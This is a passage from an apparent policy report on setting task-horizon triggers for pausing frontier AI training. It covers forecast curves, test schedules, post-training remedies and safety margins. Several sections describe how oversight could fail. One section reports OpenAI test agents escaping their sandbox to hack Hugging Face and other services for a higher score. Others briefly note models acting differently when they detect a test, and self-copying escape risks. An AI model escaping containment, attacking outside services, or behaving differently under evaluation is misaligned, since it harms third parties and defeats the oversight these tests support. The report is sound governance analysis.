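|---|---|---|
| Variants of the best recipe, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours |
| Longest run, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours |

In each case, the later results lay close to the forecast curve. Three independent runs of the best recipe gave ceilings of about 0.61, which agreed to within about 0.02. That margin measures how much repeated runs differ, and the error of a single forecast could be larger.

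The forecasts extend only to two or three times the compute already spent, and there is a mathematical reason not to go much further. Well before the midpoint, the formula is approximately

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\,C^B$$

Early data can therefore determine the fraction but not *A* and *C*<sub>mid</sub> separately. Take two invented curves that both start at 0.20 with *B* = 2. One has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours, the other a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 4,839. At 2,000 GPU-hours they give success rates of 0.282 and 0.288, which would be hard to tell apart in a test. At 16,000 they give 0.59 and 0.75, so an operator who extends the curve before it has begun to level off is mostly guessing the ceiling.

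The curve also applies only to one model and one recipe. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that makes such a change mid-run therefore has to start the forecast again. Llama 4 Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so a curve from a small trial model would be a poor forecast for a large one. Some of the other recipes Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

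*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which success rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The simpler rule is often enough, because most runs end long before success levels off. Both fitted the existing data with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and for average scores. They varied more on coding and planning, which are closer to METR's tasks and where training was noisier.

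METR's success curve can roughly convert a success rate into a horizon if the problems all take people about the same time. An increase from 53% to 59% raises the log-odds by 0.24. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the horizon grows by 0.4 doublings, or about a third. This assumes that the model improves as much at long, unfamiliar tasks as at problems like those it trains on. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while their scores on the held-out training problems kept rising. They did not study agents that work over many steps, so their results don't directly cover the kind of training that most affects task horizons.

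Companies make their own forecasts, but outsiders can rarely check them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's account of what it saw at Anthropic, including data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores of internal models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so the public has no record of how accurate such forecasts are.

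### From compute intervals to company discretion

The first company safety frameworks set test intervals by effective compute. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

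These intervals require fewer tests during a run than they might seem to. Suppose a new run uses five times the compute of the last tested model and its algorithms are three times as efficient, which gives 15 times the effective compute. A fourfold rule requires only one test, 27% of the way through pretraining, because the next would fall after the run has ended. A twofold rule requires tests at 13%, 27% and 53%. The trigger level has to allow for growth in the horizon between tests, which with an exponent of 0.45 is a factor of about 1.9 over a fourfold interval and 1.4 over a twofold one.

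Anthropic and OpenAI later moved away from testing at fixed intervals during training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. Its February 2026 policy relies mainly on periodic risk reports. OpenAI's April 2025 policy does not use compute increases to trigger tests and mostly ties testing to deployment, although it requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level.

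The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) comes closer to what a horizon trigger needs. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to run lighter tests at suitable points in a model's life. They choose those points themselves, by time, training compute or stage of development. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to test late, so a horizon trigger would need an agreed schedule.

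A schedule also needs tests that are still hard enough for the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to reach its judgement. Staff can answer such a survey only after working with a model for a while, so it would be of little use for a checkpoint that is a few days old.

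Outside evaluators have begun to get earlier access to models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The companies could already use these models, so this is not yet testing at fixed points in a training run.

### What tests of early versions missed

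The best public comparison of two versions of one frontier model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's first test, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

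The other simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the earlier one in three, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

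Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports that conclusion with a broader comparison, which combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the earlier trend. The version that partner organisations received in April was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Some observers had concluded from tests of the early version that Mythos was nothing special.

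Tests that were too easy had also hidden the difference. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks included six that were longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a strict limit on how much text it could use. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. To test checkpoints repeatedly during a run, an evaluator needs tasks that the first checkpoint mostly fails and a fixed text limit so that the scores are comparable. The evaluator also needs a separate test with a much higher limit, because AISI found that recent models gain the most from extra text.

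The gap between versions is sometimes smaller. The chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic includes two internal models, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", that have the same dates as public ones. dprkay infers that each internal model comes from the same pretraining as the public model with its date, and reads gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between them on Anthropic's capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, three weeks adds about 14% to the horizon. At the same rate, the four months between the two versions of Mythos Preview would slightly more than double the horizon, though cyber skills may have improved more than others.

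These comparisons suggest a *K* of between 1.1 and 2 for a checkpoint that has already had a good deal of post-training. For a branch that has had only a little, *K* could be much higher, since the horizon grew roughly 16-fold from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. If a branch halfway through pretraining has a horizon of 30 hours and γ is 0.45, the remaining pretraining raises the forecast to 41 hours. A *K* of 1.1 then gives 45 hours, a *K* of 2 gives 82, and a *K* of 16 gives about 660, or nearly four working months. Whether the forecast reaches a trigger set at one month would therefore depend almost entirely on *K*, which nobody has measured for current models.

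METR's public chart has a similar weakness. Its point for Mythos Preview comes from an early version, even though METR added the point a month after partners had received the stronger version. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which could make any version look weaker than it is.

Tests on regular dates can also miss a sudden improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. Tests every three months, as in Anthropic's first policy, could have taken place before and after such a jump, with none during it.

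### Pausing the run or letting it continue

While the evaluator works, the developer can pause the run or continue it. Pausing is technically easy. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, most of them unplanned, and restarted from a checkpoint each time. The cost of a pause is mainly idle chip time. If a run uses 100,000 chips at two dollars an hour each, two idle weeks would cost 67 million dollars, although the developer could use some of the chips for the test itself or for other work.

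Continuing pretraining while a checkpoint is tested adds little risk. If the evaluator receives a model on day 60 of a 120-day run and reports on day 74, compute has grown by 23%. If the horizon grows as a power of compute, it has risen by about 10% with an exponent of 0.45 and 17% with an exponent of 0.74, much less than the measurement error. Preparing the branch also takes time, and if it adds another week, compute has grown by 35% when the result arrives.

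A compromise is to let the run continue up to a fixed amount of extra compute, then pause it until the result arrives. With a 10% allowance, the run in this example would continue for six days and pause for eight. The developer would lose less time than with a full pause, and the operator would know in advance how much more training the model could get before the result arrived.

Reinforcement learning gives a stronger reason to pause, because a model's abilities can change faster during it. If the stage lasts six weeks and the evaluator receives a checkpoint after two, a developer that keeps training will have doubled its reinforcement-learning compute by the time a two-week test ends. In the steep part of the curve from the earlier example, that doubling raises the success rate from 0.41 to 0.53. The operator could reduce the number of pauses by running a small set of hard tasks every few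 days and pausing for the full test only when the model begins to solve them.

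## Measuring the finished model and what a halt can still do then

Once training ends, the operator no longer has to guess how much the rest of the run, including post-training, will add to the model's task horizon.

### The case for waiting

Waiting to measure the finished model avoids halting a harmless run because of a bad forecast. In January 2026, the steepest of METR's trends implied a horizon of 90 hours by 20 November, but METR then measured a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours. If the danger level had been 80 hours, an operator who trusted that trend would have stopped a model that reached only half that level.

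An agreement can also hold a party to a measurement more easily than to a forecast, because others can check the measurement. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so Nguyen and Fithian could recompute the horizons of 26 models with a different statistical method, and ErnestScribbler could test the effect of errors in the human times. Mistakes can be found quickly. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 and corrected an error in its curve-fitting 11 days later. According to *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the correction cut the model's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. A trigger set at 14 hours would have wrongly halted the developer for those 11 days.

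Repeating the test is harder than repeating the statistical analysis. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so a second evaluator would need access to those tasks as well as to the model. When METR remeasured models in January 2026 with new tasks and new testing software, most results fell within the old confidence intervals. But it remeasured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. An agreement that relies on repeatable results would need a secure copy of each tested model, at least until the parties had settled any dispute about it.

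### The remedies left after a run

If the finished model is above the trigger, the operator can still do several things:

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the next run | No stronger model follows | The current model remains |
| Bar further post-training | The horizon stays closer to the measured value | Anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore the bar |
| Restrict use | Fewer people and programs can use the model's abilities | The company has to police its own staff |
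| Secure the weights (the model's parameters) | Theft becomes harder | It does nothing about copies already taken |
| Delete the weights | The developer no longer has the model | The developer still knows how to train it again |

None of these prevents the model from existing, which is why MIRI argues that the measurement may come too late. Stopping the next run does the most, because the measurement comes before that model has been trained. Deletion achieves less than it seems to, because it works only if the developer finds every copy, and it leaves behind any smaller models trained on the deleted model's output. It also makes the measurement impossible to repeat.

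In August 2026, OpenAI used a milder combination of these remedies for its upcoming model, Astra. An article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's office website quotes the company saying early tests were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the US government it would delay the release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, it also isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, improved how it stored the weights, and halted any Astra work that didn't meet the new controls.

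OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, and a horizon trigger could use the same standard. But the restrictions only delayed the model's release. By 20 November, GPT-6 Astra was public and METR had tested it.

Companies that choose their own remedies may choose very different ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's response with Anthropic's. Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the promise in February 2026. A company has more to lose from a halt after it has paid for a finished model than when the model was only planned. The parties would therefore do better to agree on the consequences before the test, while nobody knows whose model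 will exceed the limit first.

### Theft and internal use before the result arrives

METR's test takes one to two weeks or more. If someone steals the weights during that time, a halt can stop the developer but not the thief.

The developer may also start using the model for its own research the day it is finished. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much such use speeds up researchers at Anthropic. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas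 sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models.

Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. If it is right, two weeks of internal use give researchers the equivalent of 20 weeks of labour but only two weeks of computing. Much of that gain would come from models the company already had, so only the new model's extra contribution counts as a drawback of waiting. But after a halt, researchers would still know any training methods they had discovered in the meantime.

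Judging whether a model has crossed a line can take much longer than two weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold is not a task horizon, and METR's review was part of a much larger investigation, so a routine test would be faster. Still, horizons now double in about 16 weeks, the time between those two dates.

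### The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's pause

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the break-in as the agents' own attempt to get a higher score. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, and The Next Web counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents within three weeks. Astra, OpenAI's next model, took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

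The same thing could happen in a test of a checkpoint. But a finished model is usually the strongest version, and a useful test of its horizon has to include tools and enough time for long tasks. Removing the tools makes the test safer but also makes the model look weaker.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next. It immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any job that could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then checked each kind of job before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

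The company now requires stronger isolation and monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models above a certain strength use tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

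The episode is good evidence that a frontier company can stop reinforcement learning partway through. However, if horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by only about 9% in two weeks, so such a pause allows time for repairs but hardly changes the trend. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company paused evaluation as well as training and lost ground to competitors as a result. Pausing evaluation is awkward for a horizon trigger because the operator loses the measurement just when the models look most dangerous.

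### Why the end of training does not fix the horizon

A finished model's horizon can still rise if someone gives the model better tools, more compute for each task, or further training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, appear to have made the first systematic estimate of such gains. They expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

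For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose makers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning to use the tools was therefore worth at least a 20-fold increase in compute on those tests. Davidson and colleagues made similar comparisons for other techniques:

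| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
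| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques they studied gave a gain of more than five, usually for less than 1% of the original training compute. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about 50 million dollars, so 1% would be half a million, which many organisations could afford if they had the weights. As the last row also shows, deleting a model may not remove its influence, since its explanations can still be used to improve smaller models.

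The researchers ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains are often limited to one kind of task, and gains from different techniques may not multiply when combined. With the compute exponent of 0.45 measured in Llama and Qwen, a fivefold gain would double the task horizon and a 20-fold gain would roughly quadruple it, if the gain applied to METR's tasks as a whole.

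The effect of extra computing can also be estimated from METR's success curve. Suppose a user runs a model *k* times on a task and can recognise a correct result. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% when *p* is 8.3%. Using the slope of 0.6 from the first example of METR's curve, the horizon would become 16 times as long. But real attempts are not independent. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would not have helped with those. If repetition can raise the success rate at that length from a half to two thirds, the horizon becomes about 2.2 times as long.

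Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that changes to the test setup now matter less than further training. A commenter in tdko's thread says GPT-5's horizon would have been 161 minutes instead of 137, or 18% longer, if METR had left out spurious failures. The new testing software METR adopted in January 2026 explained only a small part of the changes in its estimates. Before releasing models, developers now train them to reason step by step and use tools, so outsiders have fewer easy gains left to find.

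Further post-training can add far more. The horizon rose roughly 16-fold from GPT-4o to o3, with almost the same pretraining loss. If horizon scales with training compute to a power between 0.45 and 0.74, that rise corresponds to between 450 and 40 times as much compute. This conversion is crude, and o3's reinforcement learning took much more compute than the techniques in the 2023 survey. Ivanov also estimated in 2026 that about half of yearly progress in open-weight models comes from improvements that leave pretraining loss unchanged. If the operator wants the measured horizon to remain a fair guide, the ban on further post-training is probably the most important restriction on a model that the developer keeps.

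### When a late reading is enough

Measuring a model only after training is enough if the first model above the trigger is still well below the danger level. That requires each model to be only a small step beyond the last, with several such steps left between that first model and the danger level.

METR has used similar reasoning in its own risk assessments. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it noted that the risks from automated AI research, and from models that copy themselves and escape control, can arise before a public release. It therefore asked whether the model was a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5, and extended past trends to judge development over the next six months. METR explicitly assumed that the trend would not break.

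Recent steps between models vary a good deal. tdko's thread gives METR's original horizons for the first four models in this table:

| Step | Time between releases | Horizon before and after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | About four months | 92 to 137 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | About four months | 68 to 113 minutes | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Two and a half months | 5.3 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
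| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Two months | No reliable measurement | About 2.9, estimated from Anthropic's capability index |

Kwa and colleagues give o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, which would reduce the step to GPT-5 to a factor of 1.2. Either figure fits ryan_greenblatt's view that progress in 2025 had no very large jumps. The step to Opus 4.6 is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for that model runs from the same horizon as Opus 4.5 to one 12 times as long. METR's next result gave GPT-5.3 a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2, so some of these differences are surely noise.

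METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the increase in horizon from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview has to be estimated from other tests. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so the gain equals six months of progress at that rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 2.9-fold in that time. The steepest trend that Anthropic fitted to its scores would imply about a sevenfold increase, to 87 hours in April. That is hard to believe given METR's figure of about 40 hours for models tested in November.

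If a rule based on small steps had been adopted when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an unusually large step, Mythos Preview, would have come within the rule's first six months. This doesn't refute METR's assessment, which concerned an OpenAI model and allowed for a break in the trend.

Suppose the best measured horizon is 40 hours and the danger level is a working month of 170 hours. If each model's horizon is 1.5 times the last, the next three models stay below the danger level. If each step is as large as the estimated jump to Mythos Preview, only the next model stays below it, at 116 hours. Better tools or repeated attempts could then double that to 232 hours, so measuring the model only after training would not be enough. If the danger level is a working year of about 2,000 hours, even two jumps of that size followed by a doubling would give less than 700 hours. An operator could then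 wait to measure the next model until it was finished, provided that the developer did no further post-training before the result arrived.

Like a forecast, this calculation should start from the best internal model. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's index, a gap almost as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

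## Setting the trigger below the danger level to allow for delay and error

A trigger set exactly at the danger level would usually fire too late, because a model can cross that level between two tests, a test can understate the model's task horizon, and training may continue while people decide what to do. The operator therefore needs to set the trigger below the danger level by some factor, called the safety margin.

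### Turning the gap between tests into a number

Suppose the operator tests a model each time its training compute has grown by a factor of *k*. If the compute exponent is γ, the horizon can grow by a factor of *k*^γ before the next test. A model just under the trigger at one test must still be under the danger level at the next, so the trigger must be below the danger level by at least that factor.

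The margin also has to cover errors in the tests. Assume that the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the measured horizon follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true one. Let *s* be the typical error factor, so that about two thirds of readings are within a factor *s* of the truth. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. A reading is therefore too low by more than *s* to the power 1.645 only one time in 20, and a trigger with 95% protection is

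$$Y_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{Y_{\text{danger}}}{k^{\gamma}\times s^{1.645}}$$

Suppose the danger level is 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, and *s* is 1.5, which gives an error factor of 1.95. Suppose also that γ is 0.7, near the top of the range measured in models that share a training recipe. If the operator tests at every fourfold increase in compute, the horizon can grow 2.64-fold between tests. Multiplying this by the error factor gives a total margin of 5.1, which puts the trigger at about 31 hours. If the operator tests at every doubling instead, the horizon can grow only 1.62-fold between tests, and the trigger rises to about 51 hours.

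| Compute exponent γ | Trigger with a test at every fourfold increase | Trigger with a test at every doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 hours | 62 hours |
| 0.7 | 31 hours | 51 hours |
| 1.0 | 21 hours | 41 hours |

Frequent testing makes the choice of γ less important and allows a higher trigger, but even with constant testing, the error factor would keep the trigger at or below 82 hours.

Both triggers in the main example, 31 and 51 hours, are above the 16-hour limit within which METR considered its measurements reliable in May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, but the human times for those tasks are mostly estimates. The best public models have reached about 40 hours, so a 31-hour trigger adopted today would require an immediate halt. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach the 51-hour trigger about five weeks after the November results.

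Whoever sets the trigger should define the unit of time as carefully as the number. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* points out that a 24-hour task takes a person three working days, not one. A month is about 160 working hours but 720 hours of calendar time. If two parties read "one month" differently, the 4.5-fold difference would use up nearly the whole margin.

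### How large the error is

An *s* of 1.5 is realistic for a careful test of a model well within the range METR can measure. METR reported a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. If that is a 95% interval, *s* is 1.48.

The error is largest near the top of the range, among the models that an operator would most need to measure. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies an *s* of 1.9. With that value, the two triggers in the main example fall from 31 and 51 hours to 21 and 34 hours.

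Some errors have a known direction, and the operator should correct for them before applying the margin. For example, a checkpoint that has had little post-training will look weaker than the finished model. Noise in the human completion times makes the strongest models look stronger than they are. In its March note, METR estimated that removing this noise might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Without a correction for this noise, the trigger would fire early, which is safer than firing late.

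Repeated testing does not reduce an error that affects every test in the same way, such as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for consistently fast or slow human times. Treating it as a second, independent error raises *s* from 1.5 to about 2.5 and lowers the 31-hour trigger to 13 hours. The parties could avoid most of this effect by defining the danger level on the same tasks and human times as the trigger, since the error would then affect both equally. They would still not know exactly how much real work the danger level represents.

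The formula also assumes that models do worse as tasks get longer, which isn't true of every set of tasks. METR's January note cites an OpenAI result on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR did not know why. On a set like that, a 50% horizon may mean little, and a wider margin would not help.

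A forecast of the finished model's horizon already includes growth up to the end of the run, so its trigger needs only the error factor. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours and her March guess of more than 100 missed the November figure of about 40 hours by factors of at least 1.7 and 2.5. If *s* is 2 for such forecasts, an operator with a danger level of 160 hours should stop any planned run whose central forecast is above 51 hours. An operator who uses the upper end of the forecast interval should compare it with the danger level itself, because using a lowered trigger would count the same error twice.

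### Allowing for growth after the test

The formula so far assumes that training stops when the evaluator takes the copy to be tested. If development continues for *m* months of testing and decision-making, and the doubling time is *D* months, the trigger becomes

$$Y_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{Y_{\text{danger}}}{k^{\gamma}\times s^{1.645}\times 2^{m/D}}$$

If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.68 during a three-month delay. Allowing for that growth lowers the triggers in the main example to about 19 and 30 hours. Delays can be this long even though the test itself takes only one or two weeks. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered.

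The delay factor also depends on how fast AI progresses, which experts have recently misjudged. Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was about 2 times. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a three-month delay would require a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.68.

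The doubling time describes growth across successive models, which benefit from new algorithms as well as more compute. Within one run the algorithms mostly stay the same, so the horizon depends on how much the run's cumulative compute has grown. With γ at 0.7, the horizon lengthens 2.64-fold between day 30 and day 120, when compute quadruples. Between day 90 and day 180 of a longer run, compute only doubles and the horizon lengthens 1.62-fold. The doubling time gives a factor of 1.68 for either three-month period.

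If the only danger during the delay is the run under test, the operator should replace the calendar factor with the growth in that run's compute. If the developer can meanwhile improve its methods or finish another model, the calendar factor is the better choice. Multiplying the two factors would count the extra compute twice.

An operator can make the same mistake when an agreement sets its test intervals by effective compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 15-fold a year and quadruples in about six months. Over that period, the compute formula gives a 2.6-fold increase in the horizon, and a four-month doubling time gives a 2.9-fold increase. Both figures estimate the same growth, so an operator who multiplied them would allow for a 7.7-fold increase and set the trigger far too low.

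The factors for the test interval and the delay should be combined when they cover different periods. The interval factor covers the time from the last clear test to the one that reaches the trigger, and the delay factor covers the time from that test to the halt. In the 120-day example, though, a three-month delay after the test on day 30 lasts until the next fourfold test is due. The operator would have to pause the run or treat that whole period as a single interval.

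### The price of a wide margin and of a narrow one

A wide margin halts runs that would have been harmless. With a danger level of 160 hours and a trigger at 31 hours, developers give up about nine months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Because of test error, even a model with a true horizon of 20 hours, an eighth of the danger level, has a 14% chance of measuring above 31 hours and being stopped.

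A narrow margin makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. If the operator allowed for growth between tests but not for error, the trigger would be 61 hours. A model with a true horizon of 61 hours would then have an even chance of passing, and it could reach 160 hours before the next test.

The right level of protection depends on how the parties weigh missing a dangerous model against halting a harmless one. If they know only a model's measured horizon, a reading at the 31-hour trigger implies a 5% chance that the model will reach the danger level before the next test. Halting is then worthwhile if the first mistake would be at least 19 times as bad as the second. The ratio is 4 for 80% protection, with a trigger of 43 hours, and 99 for 99% protection, with a trigger of 24 hours.

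Many people who favour a halt would put the ratio far above 19, because a needless halt can end once a better test is available, whereas a model that has been copied or stolen cannot be recalled. But a series of halts that later proved needless could lead parties to leave the agreement. Better tests would reduce both risks. If *s* fell from 1.5 to 1.2, the trigger with fourfold intervals would rise from 31 to 45 hours without reducing protection.

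### The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published an explicit margin of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning when a model's effective compute would still have to grow sixfold to reach the level of concern. It tested after every fourfold increase, and made the buffer larger than that so that training could continue safely during a test.

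The policy's definition of a dangerous model included a second margin. A model counted as having reached the next level if further post-training, at less than 1% of its total training cost, could get it there. This margin would cover many of the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

If a warning test came back positive and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate. If the model turned out to be further from danger than the buffer required, the company could write new tests and continue training. If the model had already passed the level of concern, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. The right to replace an overcautious test makes sense in a company policy, but in an agreement between rivals it would give each party a way to argue against an unwelcome result.

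The buffer looks fairly thin by this formula. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute uses up most of a sixfold buffer and leaves a factor of 1.5 in compute for error and delay. With γ at 0.7, that is a factor of 1.33 in the horizon. If the test error *s* is 1.5, the protection is about 76%, even if training stops during the test. Protection of 95% would require a buffer of about tenfold. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's thresholds were not task horizons. Anthropic also expected that higher safety levels might need a wider buffer or a test at every doubling of compute. Testing at every doubling would give about 97% protection with the sixfold buffer.

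In its reflections on the policy, Anthropic described putting this schedule into practice, including tests during training. Google DeepMind's sixfold figure from 2024 was an interval between tests, which is different from Anthropic's buffer.

Later versions of the policy moved away from this design. The October 2024 version let six months of other improvements accumulate, enough time for horizons to grow 2.8-fold if they double every four months. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered delays in putting the required safeguards in place. The company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were ready. The periodic risk reports in the February 2026 version may take in more evidence than a single threshold can, but a horizon trigger needs a fixed limit on how much a model can improve between tests.

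### How a sudden jump would defeat the formula

The formula allows only for the growth that γ predicts. In the main example with fourfold intervals, a model with a measured horizon just below 31 hours reaches the danger level if its horizon grows 5.1-fold before the next test. If the last test understated the horizon by a factor of 1.95, 2.64-fold growth is enough.

The horizon rose about 16-fold from GPT-4o to o3. To allow for a jump of that size and for test error, the trigger would have to be around five hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 passed in November 2025. OpenAI released o1 between GPT-4o and o3, so testing o1 would have divided the increase into smaller steps.

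A horizon can also jump while the model's ability rises smoothly, as it does across the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. Nobody has shown that a similar stretch exists at longer horizons. But if one began at 30 hours, where their data end, and also covered a 15-fold range, it would extend to 450 hours. A model just under the 31-hour trigger could then pass the danger level after a modest improvement.

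Most of the direct evidence from 2025, including the record ryan_greenblatt reviewed, suggests gradual progress. That November, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend improvement, with a horizon only 18% longer than GPT-5's. The best support for a constant γ comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who found a roughly straight line within Llama and Qwen across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The horizons in that range were far shorter than those a trigger would use.

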